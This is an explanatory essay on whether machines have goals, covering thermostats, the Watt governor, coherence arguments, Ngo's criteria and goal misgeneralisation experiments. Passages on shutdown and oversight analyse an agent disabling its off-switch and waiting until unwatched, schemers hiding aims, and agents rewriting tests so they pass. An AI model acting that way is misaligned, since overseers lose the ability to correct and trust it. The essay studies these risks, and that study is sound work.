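A frame of reference is a set of these four choices. Abel and colleagues call the choices arbitrary and offer a philosophical argument, not a formal proof.

The examples show that someone has to choose a frame, but not that every choice is equally good. We can draw the thermostat's boundary around the switch, the switch and heater, or the whole house. With any of these boundaries, someone who thinks its goal is 25 degrees will wrongly expect the heater to be on when the room is at 22. The zero reward function fits all behaviour only because it rules nothing out, and on MacDermott and colleagues' measure it scores 0 for every system. We can also choose a frame in which the marble is an agent that wants to reach the bottom of the bowl,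 but this adds no predictions to those we can already make from gravity.

Abel and colleagues leave open how to choose a frame, but mention predictive or explanatory power as one possible principle. If that principle works, many choices of frame are not arbitrary. Some would still be arbitrary, because two frames can fit all observations so far equally well, as in the corridor example. An experiment can still decide between two such frames if they make different predictions about a new situation.

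Even the boundary may depend less on the observer than Abel and colleagues suggest. In *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, Biehl (2018) tries to derive it from a system's dynamics. He proposes that a pattern in space and time is a single entity if every part of it makes every other part more probable. For example, two parts that each occur half the time would occur together a quarter of the time if they were independent. If they in fact occur together half the time, each makes the other more likely. Biehl scores the whole pattern against every way of dividing it into parts and takes the lowest score, so one part that the rest doesn't make more probable is enough to disqualify it. The calculation is impractical for large systems without approximations. The definition also counts soap bubbles as entities, and the thesis doesn't define goals, so at best it supplies one of the four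 conditions.

### The Watt governor

James Watt's governor keeps a steam engine at a nearly constant speed. The engine turns an upright spindle with two heavy balls on hinged arms. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and the arms rise, which partly closes the steam valve and slows the engine. When it slows down, the arms drop and the valve opens.

At a steady speed, the arm angle ψ and the engine speed ω satisfy

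cos ψ = g/(l n² ω²) and k cos ψ = G,

where g is the acceleration due to gravity, l the length of the arms, n the gear ratio, G the load on the engine and k a constant that relates the arms' height to the engine's torque. Together these give ω² = gk/(l n² G). A load 10 per cent heavier therefore lowers the speed by about 5 per cent. Like the proportional thermostat, the governor leaves an error that depends on the disturbance.

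The philosopher Tim van Gelder made the governor famous in 1995 by proposing it, instead of the computer, as a model of the mind. *Representation in Dynamical Systems* (2021) explains that a computer doing the same job would start by measuring the engine's speed. The governor has no symbols for speed or anything else. Van Gelder argued that the arm angle and the engine speed influence each other continuously, without one representing the other.

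Baltieri, Buckley and Bruineberg (2020), in *Predictions in the eye of the beholder*, showed that one can nevertheless describe the governor as perceiving, predicting and acting. They used active inference, a theory on which an agent reduces the difference between what it predicts and what it senses, either by revising its estimate or by changing the world. They treat the governor as an agent that observes its own arm angle and has a simple model of what causes it:

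observed angle = x + noise

rate of change of x = −α(x − ψ₀) + noise.

Here x is a hidden state of the engine, ψ₀ is the angle at which the arms settle, and α is how quickly the agent expects x to return there. If α is very large, the agent's estimate of x goes straight to ψ₀. To reduce its prediction error, the agent then acts according to

rate of change of action = −c × p × (ψ − ψ₀),

where c describes how its actions affect the angle and p is its confidence in its observations. The ordinary mechanics of the engine, simplified for small disturbances, gives

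rate of change of speed = −sin ψ₀ × (k/I) × (ψ − ψ₀),

where I is the flywheel's moment of inertia, or resistance to changes in speed. The two equations match if c is sin ψ₀ and p is k/I.

The match is exact, but only because of how Baltieri and colleagues chose the terms. Doubling the flywheel's inertia halves the governor's "confidence" in what it observes. Its "perception" ignores the arms, since the estimate goes to ψ₀ wherever they are. ψ₀ also depends on the load, so when a heavier load slows the engine, the governor "expects" the new angle. An engineer would say that the governor had failed to hold the intended speed, but on this description it cannot fail in that way, because its goal is whatever angle the arms settle at.

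Baltieri and colleagues similarly argue that the model belongs to the scientist who wrote it down, and that looking for it inside the governor would be a category mistake. They add that one could just as well treat the engine as the agent and the governor as its environment.

### Descriptions that fit every stable system

Active inference is part of a broader framework, the free energy principle, which its supporters apply to anything that keeps itself distinct from its surroundings. *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (2022) calls the principle almost tautological and compares it to the principle of least action in physics, which, on its own, no experiment could refute. But a specific model within the framework can be wrong. So the fact that a system fits the framework is no evidence that it has goals. *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle* makes the same point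 about a thermostat, which one can describe as "predicting" a steady temperature and making the prediction come true, though it is easier to call it a feedback system.

*A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle* (2022) distinguishes being a model from having and using one. A governor may be a model of its engine, in the sense that an observer can read the engine's speed from the governor's arms. To be justified, the claim that a system has and uses a model should lead to new predictions that we can test. Baltieri and colleagues' description of the governor fails this test because it reproduces equations that engineers already had.

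Horsman, Stepney and colleagues (2026) disagree with van Gelder. In *When does a control system compute?*, they conclude that all control systems, including governors and thermostats, compute and represent. They argue that talk of representation is useful because it explains why engineers designed the governor's linkages as they did and puts mechanical, digital and human controllers in one class. Both are reasonable uses of the word, but neither helps us predict anything new about what a governor will do. If every control system computes, learning that the governor computes adds nothing to knowing that it is a control system.

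General results can still be informative if they separate trivial cases from substantial ones. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proves that an observer can interpret any system that keeps things within acceptable limits as having beliefs about its environment. For each internal state of the system, the observer lists the environmental states that can accompany it while regulation continues, and treats that list as the system's belief. These beliefs update consistently because a system that starts within the regulated set of states stays there.

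The theorem applies even to a doorstop, which has only one state and therefore one belief that never changes. Virgo and colleagues see little reason to take that belief seriously. A detective's beliefs, by contrast, change with every clue. The observer chooses what to count as the system and its goal, but whether the system's states track the environment as the detective's do is a fact about the system. An on/off thermostat has two states and so at most two beliefs, one fewer than McCarthy gave it. A coding agent's record of failed tests can take an enormous number of states, so an interpretation of the agent's beliefs has far more chances to be wrong.

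## Which kinds of goal-directedness make an AI system dangerous

One can describe a doorstop, an engine governor and a coding agent as having beliefs or goals, so that description alone doesn't show which systems need safeguards against resistance. The people responsible for an AI system have to decide how much access to give it, how closely to watch it, and whether they can fix a fault by blocking one kind of output. These decisions depend less on whether the system counts as having goals than on whether it will find ways around the people supervising it. Making them requires one or more dividing lines between systems, even if no natural boundary exists.

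Richard Ngo's essay series *AGI safety from first principles* (2020) lists three ways in which AI systems might gain too much power. They might seek it as a means to something else, seek it for its own sake, or gain it without aiming at it, for example because people hand it over. Most of the debate concerns power as a means.

### Instrumental goals and shutdown

An instrumental goal is something a system pursues because it helps to reach another goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that some instrumental goals are useful for a very wide range of final goals. Ngo's examples include self-preservation, acquiring resources and self-improvement. Self-preservation is useful for so many goals because a system can't make coffee, prove a theorem or run a factory once someone has switched it off.

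A small calculation shows how this works. Suppose an AI agent is certain to finish its task if it keeps running, but on any given day there is a 1 per cent chance that its operators will switch it off for reasons of their own. If the task takes n days, the agent finishes with probability 0.99^n. It could also disable the switch first, with a 5 per cent chance of ruining the task in the process. If it ranks plans only by how likely the task is to get done, it will disable the switch whenever

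0.99^n < 0.95,

which is true for any task of six days or more. For a task of 100 days, the chance of finishing is 37 per cent with the switch and 95 per cent without it. The result is the same whatever the task is, and fear of death plays no part in it.

A thermostat will also miss its target if someone unplugs the heater, yet it does nothing about the plug. An integral thermostat would keep adding up the error and call for more and more heat, but calling for heat is the only means of correcting errors that its designer gave it. The argument about the switch applies only to a system that compares different means by their predicted effects, including means that nobody built in. *E. coli* is no more dangerous than the thermostat in this respect, because it can only run and tumble, however badly it needs food.

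Searching among plans isn't enough to make a system dangerous either. A satellite navigator compares routes by travel time and picks a new one when traffic builds up. But it searches only among routes, so it will never find a plan to close a road to other drivers.

### Ngo's six criteria

Ngo treats goal-directedness as a combination of six abilities, each a matter of degree. He offers them as a starting point, not a complete definition.

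| Criterion | What the system does | A system that lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| Self-awareness | Understands that it is part of the world and affects it | A detailed model of physics or language that leaves itself out |
| Planning | Considers many sequences of actions, including long ones | A question-answering system that considers only ways to divide up the question |
| Consequentialism | Picks a plan by the value of its outcome | Someone who follows a rule whatever the result |
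| Scale | Takes account of effects far away and far in the future | An agent that cares only about small-scale events |
| Coherence | Works as a unit towards the plan it judges best | A group whose members want different things |
| Flexibility | Adapts its plan as circumstances change | An agent that can carry out a plan but not rethink it |

Ngo thinks a calculator probably has none of these traits, a satellite navigator has a little consequentialism, and most animals have some self-awareness, consequentialism and coherence.

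The agent with the switch needs several of them. Without consequentialism, it would not compare 95 per cent with 37 per cent. It could instead follow a rule such as "never touch the switch", just as people keep promises they would gain from breaking. Without self-awareness, its model of the world would contain no switch connected to itself, so it would not predict that its work stops when someone uses the switch.

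The agent's choice also depends on whether its model of the world includes the overseers. Suppose the operators have an even chance of noticing any attempt to disable the switch, and would respond by shutting the agent down at once. The agent's chance of finishing the task if it tries to disable the switch drops from 95 to 47.5 per cent, so trying improves its odds only for tasks of 75 days or more. Monitoring therefore deters a consequentialist up to a point. But an agent that can tell when nobody is watching can wait until then to disable the switch, which brings the threshold back to six days.

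The number of days stands for the system's planning horizon. An agent that looks only a day ahead gains nothing by disabling the switch. This may be why people in alignment care so much about timescales. *Literature Review on Goal-Directedness* (2021) found a link between goal-directedness and far-sightedness in almost every alignment source it covered, though the link is uncommon elsewhere. The devaluation tests on rats, for example, don't require a rat to plan a month ahead.

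Scale matters because a system that only wants to answer one email would gain nothing from seizing infrastructure such as a power station. Training tasks are small and short, so Ngo doesn't expect training to select directly for large aims. He expects small aims to grow, as they have in people. Some people work for results centuries away, although evolution never selected for this. Similarly, a system rewarded for gathering resources in a simulation might come to want as many resources as possible. This would be goal misgeneralisation, in which a system competently pursues a goal other than the one its developers intended.

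Limiting an AI's goal removes only some of the danger. Kiefer (2025), in *On the possibility of deep alignment*, remarks that a "paperclip stabilizer" is perhaps less threatening than a paperclip maximiser, the AI in a well-known thought experiment that turns the whole planet into paperclips. A target with an upper limit removes the reason to gather resources for ever, but not the reason to disable the switch. The agent in the calculation had that reason even though its only task was finite.

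Coherence keeps a system's aim stable across situations, so the system can carry an advantage from one situation into the next. If its aim changed from day to day, it would undo much of its own work. Flexibility lets the system try another route after its operators block the first, which the thermostat cannot do.

A system could have all six abilities and still be safe. Ngo gives the example of an agent that might never seek influence over people because its goal is to remain subordinate to them. A low score doesn't guarantee safety either, since a program that traded shares very well without understanding the effects on society could gain a great deal of power without aiming to.

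### Does intelligence bring goals with it?

Someone who would pay a penny to swap tea for coffee, another to swap coffee for juice, and a third to swap juice for tea can end up three pence poorer with the same tea they started with. Coherence theorems generalise from cases like this, and show roughly that anyone who avoids such losses behaves as if they were maximising the expected value of some utility function. A highly intelligent AI system would presumably avoid such losses. Many people concluded that it would therefore maximise a utility function, and so would seek resources and resist shutdown.

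Rohin Shah (2018) showed in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* that this conclusion doesn't follow, because any behaviour maximises some utility function. Let U(h, a) be 1 if the system would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise. Suppose a robot twitches left, left, right, whatever happens around it. It scores 3, one point for each twitch, and any other sequence of three twitches would score at most 2. The robot is a perfect utility maximiser, yet it has no use for resources and will not resist anyone.

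The penny trades don't rule out such cases, because a system might value that exact series of swaps. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, gives the example of a traveller who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. If the traveller wanted to spend time in Paris, the airline hasn't exploited them.

Shah also points out that Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives*, a classic source for the argument about instrumental goals, defines an artificial intelligence as a system with goals that it tries to accomplish by acting in the world. Omohundro thus assumes goals and derives the drive for self-protection from them. Shah claims only that intelligence does not by itself imply goals, and leaves open whether people will build systems with goals anyway.

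One reply is that a utility function should count as a goal only if it explains the behaviour well. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, by a writer called Ronny, accepts Shah's argument as technically sound but thinks it misses this connection. The robot's utility function is as long as the list of its twitches, so it explains no more than the beliefs attributed to Dennett's lectern did. This reply keeps the concept of a goal meaningful, but it doesn't show that intelligent systems have goals, since an intelligent system need not have a short utility function. Shah's objection, quoted in the *Literature Review*, was that such a definition captures what people mean by goals without telling them much about the risk from AI.

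In her reply, Grace agrees that coherence rules out no behaviour, but argues that it makes some behaviour more likely. In her example, an assistant program agrees to a gym membership for its user at $5 a week, upgrades to one with morning classes at $7, and then cuts the price to $6 by giving up everything but the evenings. An observer could invent a utility function that these choices maximise, but if the assistant in fact prefers having money to wasting it, it is failing by its own standards. The assistant, its developers or a competitor then has a reason to do better. Repairing such a fault makes the system push harder for whatever it already favoured, and is very unlikely to produce a system whose only goal is to twitch.

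Grace doesn't claim that this pressure is strong, since humans are still inconsistent after hundreds of thousands of years. The pressure may not apply at all to a system without anything like preferences. But training can give a system something like preferences, because the reward in a game or a coding task usually depends on the outcome. That makes goals in advanced AI plausible, but the evidence for them has to come from how people train and use these systems, not from a theorem.

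### Building AI without goals

If intelligence doesn't bring goals with it, developers might be able to build intelligent systems without them. Ngo describes "tool AIs" that, like a calculator, follow instructions without wanting anything. He could imagine language models that answer questions no human can answer and still have none of the six abilities he links to goal-directedness. He notes that the human visual system does very useful work without being very goal-directed.

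*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) proposes Scientist AI, a system designed to explain the world without acting in it. It combines a world model, which generates theories to explain data, with an inference machine, which uses those theories to answer questions. Both account for uncertainty. Developers could also use Scientist AI as a guardrail on AI agents, by having it estimate how likely a proposed action is to cause harm and blocking the action if the probability is too high.

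But other people may add the goals back. *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* rejects some of the technical arguments for scheming AI as unfounded, but still lists this as a concern. People might use scaffolding, the software that lets a model act repeatedly and use tools, to turn AI systems into agents, and then give them large projects. Coding agents already show how easily a model that answers questions can be turned into one that acts. Ngo expects economic pressure in the same direction, because a system that can work out how to reach an assigned goal is more useful than one that needs training for every step.

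Goals might also arise without anyone intending them. Ngo thinks that agency won't emerge from intelligence alone and must be selected for during training, but he adds that complex environments do select for it, because agents that think ahead do better in them. Kiefer suggests that even a system trained only to predict could in theory learn to seize resources to make its future inputs easy to predict. A language model learning from a fixed text cannot change the next word, so its training doesn't reward attempts to influence what comes next. The danger is greater if the model's outputs affect the inputs on which developers later score it.

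A system can do harm even through its answers. If someone asks for a plan to make a company as large as possible and follows it without understanding it, the effects are much the same as if the system had carried out the plan itself. The goal came from the person, so leaving goals out of the system would not have prevented this.

### Can a system with nothing at stake share human values?

Kiefer regards a lack of real motivation as a problem for alignment rather than a solution, because a system that cannot value anything cannot share anyone's values. He therefore asks what a system needs in order to value things, and he calls alignment at that level "deep".

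Kiefer bases his answer on physics. He argues that motivation in living things comes from a general tendency towards entropy (roughly, variety and disorder), which the organism's structure channels. Random fluctuations inside a cell or a brain help produce the organism's behaviour. A digital computer has to suppress such fluctuations, because a program works only if the hardware follows it exactly. The hardware's spontaneous activity therefore contributes nothing to the program's aims, which come entirely from rules that somebody imposed. He concludes that digital systems cannot truly care about anything, including people.

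Kiefer uses this account to explain reward hacking, in which an AI system earns a high score in a way its designers did not intend. A cleaning robot rewarded for detecting no mess might switch off its camera. People do something similar when they take addictive drugs, but a person can come to want a different life. On Kiefer's account, a system that exists only to maximise reward has no grounds for wanting anything else.

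Like Jonas's argument about the torpedo, this argument concerns whose purpose a machine serves, and harm doesn't depend on that. In Rosenblueth and Wiener's example, the man running from a self-steering car is in danger whether or not the car has any stake in catching him. The agent that disabled its switch needed only a ranking of plans. Kiefer grants that a system without motivation could learn to commandeer resources. He also accepts that plankton count as deeply aligned with humans on his account, so deep alignment doesn't require agreeing with people about anything in particular.

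Kiefer's warning about trust is more useful. A system that only appears to care about people may do so in familiar situations but not in new ones. Kiefer thinks relying on that appearance would be the most serious immediate existential risk. Readers can accept the warning without accepting his physics, because the same problem arises whenever people infer a system's goals from its past behaviour.

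### Two ways to be wrong

People can mistake a reactive system for a schemer, which hides its aims from its overseers until it can pursue them safely. They can also miss a goal that a system does have. The coding agent that deletes failing tests could prompt either error. If deleting tests is only a habit from training, its developers can fix the problem by forbidding deletion. But if the agent is pursuing a failure count of zero, it will look for another way to get there, perhaps by rewriting the tests so that they always pass. Developers who miss the goal will block one trick after another, and an agent that understands its overseers may come to prefer the tricks they don't notice.

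Suspecting a harmless system of being dangerous also causes problems. Developers may withdraw a useful product, or look for hidden motives when the fault is a badly written instruction. The mistake can also spread through a field. According to *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, confused ideas about AI have probably influenced what people choose to work on.

The two errors are unlikely to cost the same. Suppose a precaution costs 1 unit and, if the system has a dangerous goal, prevents a disaster worth 1,000 units half the time. With p for the probability of such a goal, the precaution pays when

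p × 0.5 × 1,000 > 1,

so a probability above 0.2 per cent is enough. False alarms are also easier to undo. Operators can restore a system's access next month, but they may get no second chance with one that has disabled its switch. The difficulty is that this reasoning will justify almost any precaution if someone imagines a large enough disaster, so a good deal depends on whether the precaution works. Forbidding the deletion of tests will barely slow down a schemer, and a search for schemers does nothing for a system that misreads its instructions.

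### A scale for oversight

Because neither error is cheap, regulators may prefer a scale to a verdict. Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, propose one called the Functional Intentionality Test, which concerns behaviour and makes no claim about consciousness. Evaluators give a system 0 to 4 points each for purpose (P), foresight (F), volition (V, acting without a prompt), temporal commitment (T, keeping to a plan over time) and coherence (C), and take the average:

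score = (P + F + V + T + C)/5.

The average puts the system on one of five levels, from level 0 for scores below 1 to level 4 for scores of 3.6 or more. Chiappetta and Mahari call a system that scores 0 for purpose or foresight "purely reactive". People usually use that term to deny that a system has goals, but here it describes the bottom of a scale for supervising the system. They recommend standard monitoring at the lower levels. At moderate levels they add approval checkpoints, restricted tools and logging, and at higher levels they add continuous evaluation and human approval for high-impact actions. They estimate that a hypothetical assistant that drafts and revises contracts would score about 3.0, which is level 3, and they recommend that a lawyer approve its key clauses.

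The thermostat doesn't clearly belong at the bottom of the scale. It maintains its target temperature despite open windows and cold nights, which is closer to the description of a 3 for purpose than to that of a 0. But it has no foresight or volition, so its average would be only 2.2 even with full marks for commitment and coherence. The agent with the switch needed the foresight that the thermostat lacks.

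An average can hide the differences that matter most. A system that scores 4 for purpose, volition and commitment but 0 for foresight and coherence averages 2.4, the same as one that scores 2, 2, 2, 3 and 3. The first would keep acting for a long time without foreseeing the results. Chiappetta and Mahari recommend different limits for different profiles. Developers might restrict long-running work for a persistent, self-starting system with little foresight, and watch for strategic manipulation by one with strong foresight and coherence. They can also lower particular scores by design, for example by giving the system less memory.

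The survey *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, September 2026) lists the test beside Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale of goal complexity. The two lowest levels of that scale feature simple feedback loops and predictable responses. Complexity alone is a poor guide to danger, since a goal as simple as "stay switched on" can be dangerous.

Chiappetta and Mahari present their test as a proposal that still needs validation. Nobody has yet established whether different evaluators would give the same system the same score. They also warn that a system might behave differently under evaluation than in use, pretending to have more purpose than it does. A system with a good model of its overseers could equally pretend to have less.

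## Whether a trained network has goals or only its training process does

Kenton and colleagues treat a trained network and its training process much as they treat a thermostat and its designers. If actions had different effects, training would produce a different policy, so they count the training process as an agent. They expect the finished policy, whose weights are frozen, to keep acting the same way if the effects changed, so they conclude that it is generally not an agent.

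### Learning with fixed weights

Frozen weights don't have to mean fixed behaviour. A recurrent network carries some of its activations, the numbers it computes internally, from one step to the next. A language model rereads a growing record of what has happened. *Context Value Informed In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) writes such a policy as

probability of an action = π(action | present state, context),

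where the context lists the earlier states, actions and rewards. The weights inside π stay the same, but the action it favours in a given state can change as the context grows.

This ability comes from training. *Causal Reasoning from Meta-reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes two loops. In the outer loop, rewards from many tasks gradually shape the weights of a recurrent network. The inner loop runs in the network's activations and can keep learning new tasks after the weights are frozen. It works for tasks in or near the range that training covered, a limit that *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) also describes. If the effects of actions never changed during training, the network was never rewarded for detecting such a change and may not detect one later.

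*Learning on the Job* (2026) tested an agent built on the language model Mistral Large, which made four attempts at each of 97 tasks with its weights frozen. Without a memory, it solved 13 tasks at least once. When it could store instructions drawn from feedback, it solved 32, including 22 of the 84 it never solved without a memory. The improvement was not very reliable, because after solving a task, the agent solved it again on the next attempt only 65 per cent of the time.

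*Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) argues that reasoning over a temporary context is not continual learning because it makes no lasting change to the system, though the paper accepts that an external memory can carry lessons from one attempt to the next. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) found that one method of updating the weights raised average results under every way of using context that it tested. But a policy can still adapt within a temporary context even if it later forgets what it learned.

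Whether such a policy meets Kenton and colleagues' definition depends on whether its context counts as part of its rule or part of its input, as with the language model agent's record of what it has tried. Their mouse changes its rule between episodes but not within one, so the context is part of the rule if each choice counts as a separate episode. Treating each choice as a separate episode is more useful for predicting what a deployed network will do, because the world may change while the network is running and nobody will retrain it in time.

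### Swapping two buttons

A reversal test shows how much a policy can adapt. Suppose a network plays 100 rounds, pressing either a red or a blue button in each. Red delivers cheese, blue delivers bread, and the network's task is to get cheese. After round 50, the experimenter swaps the buttons' effects without announcing it.

A reactive policy that has learned to press red keeps no record of the rounds, so it presses red throughout. A policy that learns in context keeps a record, counts each round as evidence for one button or the other, and presses red unless most of the evidence favours blue. A planner uses a model of what each button does to predict the result of each press, then chooses the button that it predicts will deliver cheese.

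| Policy | After the swap | Rounds with cheese |
|---|---|---|
| Reactive | Presses red to the end | 50 |
| Learner that weighs all rounds equally | Presses red to the end | 50 |
| Learner that uses only the last ten rounds | Switches after six failures | 94 |
| Planner with a fixed model | Presses red to the end | 50 |
| Planner that corrects its model after one surprise | Switches after one failure | 99 |

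The learner that weighs all rounds equally has recorded 50 successes by the swap, so it needs 51 failures to change its choice. An experimenter who stopped at round 100 would mistake it for a reactive policy. Old evidence can also slow adaptation in real networks. In *When Context Sticks*, Rød, Streit and colleagues (2026) gave transformers, the type of network behind most language models, examples of linear functions followed by examples of quadratic ones. The more linear examples came first, the worse the networks predicted the quadratic functions. Further quadratic examples improved the predictions, but each helped less than the one before. The order of tasks in training also affected how fast a network recovered.

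A planner depends on its model in a similar way. *Scaling to Adapt* (2026) studied networks that work out how a simple world behaves from examples of actions and their results. Given examples from a world with a different rule, the networks performed worse than with no examples. A planner with an outdated model can therefore do as badly as the reactive policy, although it still chooses by predicting results.

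A high score also doesn't prove that a policy plans. The rule "after a round without cheese, press the other button" gets cheese in 99 rounds too. The experimenter can learn more by asking for bread after round 100. A planner that has corrected its model will press red at once, because it predicts that red now delivers bread. A policy that has recorded only which button earned a reward will keep pressing blue until the rewards stop, like the rats that pressed a lever from habit. This second test works only if the network has learned to act on requests.

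*From Memories to Maps* (Fang, 2025) describes a transformer trained on planning tasks inspired by experiments on rodents. The transformer learned new environments from its context. It stored intermediate results in its memory and used them when it had to choose, a method that matched neither standard planning nor standard learning from rewards.

### Learned search

A planner with a fixed model fails the reversal test, yet it still compares possible actions by what they would bring about. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimiser by this kind of search. A system qualifies if it searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but is not an optimiser, because its designer did the searching. Most image classifiers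 likewise are not optimisers, because training searched for good weights and the finished network just applies them.

However, training might produce a network that does its own searching, if searching is a good way to earn reward. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a mesa-optimiser. Nobody writes its objective. Training keeps whatever objective performs well, which may differ from the one the developers rewarded.

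In an example from Hubinger and colleagues, similar to the green door in the corridor, a network earns a reward for reaching doors that are always red, and it may learn to search for doors or for red things. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, the objective it learned determines where it goes, and the training reward no longer has any influence. They compare this to evolution, which selected people for passing on their genes but produced brains that can plan not to have children. They offer this only as an analogy.

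A system can pass either this criterion or the reversal test and fail the other. The planner with a fixed model searches but doesn't adapt, while the learner that uses the last ten rounds adapts but need not search. An ordinary chess program also searches without adapting. If someone changed how knights move, it would keep planning by the old rules. It would still be odd to say that only its programmers were looking for checkmate, so failing to adapt to new rules doesn't show that a frozen policy has no goal.

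In 2019, the debate over whether trained networks have goals was mainly about what training could produce. Engineers had built search into some networks, and other networks had learned optimisation procedures. Hubinger and colleagues assumed that a system that searches will have a coherent objective, but they admitted that search might be neither necessary nor sufficient for having one. Researchers have since looked for planning inside trained networks.

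### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues ran the best-known experiments on unintended goals, reported in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). They trained a network to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts on the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin. During training, which covered 100,000 levels and 200 million time steps, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

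The researchers then put the coin in random places. The network still avoided the hazards, but it generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level. Putting the coin in a random place in 2 per cent of training levels greatly reduced this failure. The coin may have had some influence even without that change. Langosco and colleagues estimated how often a network that couldn't see the coin would miss it, and the real network missed it somewhat less often.

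"Move right" describes the network's behavior better than "reach the end wall". When Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable, the character passed through and kept going right in all 114 cases where the network reached it. This counts against the description in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, which says the network learned the goal "go to the end of the level".

The network's training also used a second component, the critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. The critic's estimates were highest just before the wall, and seeing a coin made no discernible difference to them. So the policy and the critic had learned different things, and neither matched what the developers rewarded.

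Other games gave similar results.

- In mazes where the cheese was always in the upper right corner, the network learned to go to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere.
- A network trained to reach a yellow diagonal line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time.
- In a game that rewarded opening chests with keys, training levels had twice as many chests as keys. In levels with twice as many keys as chests, the network went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest.

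These experiments can show which goal a network follows if it has one, but they don't show that it has one. In CoinRun, the habit "move right and avoid hazards" explains the success in training, the missed coins and the walk through the wall. The network had no memory and saw only the current image, which makes it a reactive system. On the prediction view, a reactive system can still have a goal, but only if the goal predicts something that a simple rule does not. Here the goal "get as far right as possible" and the habit of moving right predict the same behaviour. A level where the network had to make a long detour to the left before it could get further right could distinguish the two.

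The maze result is harder to explain as a simple habit. A network that just moved up and right would get stuck in dead ends. To reach the corner reliably, the network has to take different turns in different mazes, sometimes away from the corner. In the key game, by contrast, the network sometimes spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the pictures in the corner of the screen that showed the keys it already had. This looks more like attraction to an image than a plan to own keys.

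Under Langosco and colleagues' formal definition, behaviour counts as goal misgeneralisation only if describing the system as an agent predicts that behaviour better than describing it as a device. They tested this with the method of Orseau and colleagues, in which lower scores are better, on scripted paths in a 20-by-20 grid. For paths to the goal's former location, the agent description scored 14.1 and the device description 30. For paths that mostly wandered at random, the device description did better, scoring 69 against 72. But they did not run this comparison on the CoinRun network, and they say the calculation quickly becomes intractable in complex environments. They also say their work does not demonstrate mesa-optimisation.

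*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) checked whether policies that did badly on the intended goal were pursuing the wrong goal or were unable to play. These policies were still skilled enough to do well on the substitute goal, which rules out incompetence. They could still have been acting from habit rather than pursuing a goal, since a skilful habit would also score well.

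The difference affects how developers might fix the problem. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that giving a planner a better model of the world should reduce incompetent behaviour, but could help the planner pursue a wrong goal more effectively. A habit of moving right involves no predictions, so a better model would have none to improve.

### Goals left over from earlier training

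Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether such networks have consistent preferences. They trained 108 agents to reach coloured shapes in mazes. Twelve agents learned to reach a single object, such as a red cross, and the other 96 learned to reach one object and then another. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects and ran 100 episodes for each of the 276 possible pairs of 24 objects.

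They gave every object a score for each agent and modelled the choice between objects A and B as

probability of choosing A = 1/(1 + exp(score of B − score of A)).

If one object's score is 1 point higher than another's, the agent chooses it over the other 73 per cent of the time. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the agent's more frequent choice in about 90 per cent of the remaining pairs. Training had not required this consistency, because it had never rewarded the agents for choosing between two goals.

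Agents also kept the preferences they learned in the first stage through the second. If the two goals shared a feature, such as a shape, the second stage strengthened the agent's preference for that feature, and the agent learned the new feature less well. Reversing the order of the stages could therefore change the final preferences considerably. Shape generally influenced these agents more than colour, but Langosco and colleagues' agents followed colour when choosing between the gem and the line, so neither result is a safe general rule.

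On the prediction view, this is better evidence of goals than the coin, because 24 scores summarise 276 choices. But the network would produce the same ranking if each colour and shape attracted it with a fixed strength, even if it did no search and did not respond to changes in what its actions do. The experiments show that the last reward a network was trained on is a poor guide to what it will pursue. This matters for language models, which developers train in several stages.

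### What a general agent must contain

The CoinRun network pursues at most one goal. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that can pursue many different goals on request. The agent takes a goal and the history so far as input and chooses an action. A goal may require several sub-goals in order, and it may offer alternatives, such as repairing a machine or finding an engineer. The goal's depth is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

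They assume that the world has a finite number of states, that the agent sees the state fully, and that it can get from any state to any other. The agent has at least two actions, and the probabilities of their results never change. The agent doesn't choose at random, and for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

Let P be the probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. Richens and colleagues prove that an observer can estimate P from the agent's choices alone, with an error of at most

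√[2P(1 − P)/((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

for any n above 1. Take the mouse on ice, which keeps its footing with probability 0.75, and let δ be 0.1. The error is then at most 0.20 for n = 11 and 0.065 for n = 101. Even if δ is 0.9, so that the agent may succeed only a tenth as often as the best possible agent, the error is at most 0.061 for n = 1,001. Unreliable agents must therefore also contain an accurate model if they can pursue long enough goals.

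In the proof, the observer offers the agent a choice of bets. Suppose the mouse will try to go right from the middle square 100 times. It can use its first action to bet that it will keep its footing at most r times, or take a different first action to bet on more than r. The observer repeats the question with r rising from 0 to 100. A perfect agent changes its bet when r reaches 75, because "at most r" then becomes more likely. From this, the observer concludes that P is about 75/100.

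Agents that pursue only immediate goals don't need such a model. If the result must come straight after the first action, the agent has to know which action is best but not how likely it is to work. Richens and colleagues prove that no procedure can use such an agent's choices to put any useful limit on P, even if the agent always chooses perfectly.

They also tried a version of the method in a simulated world with 20 states and 5 actions. At every depth tested, their agent failed completely on some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption. The average error still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agent learned to handle deeper goals.

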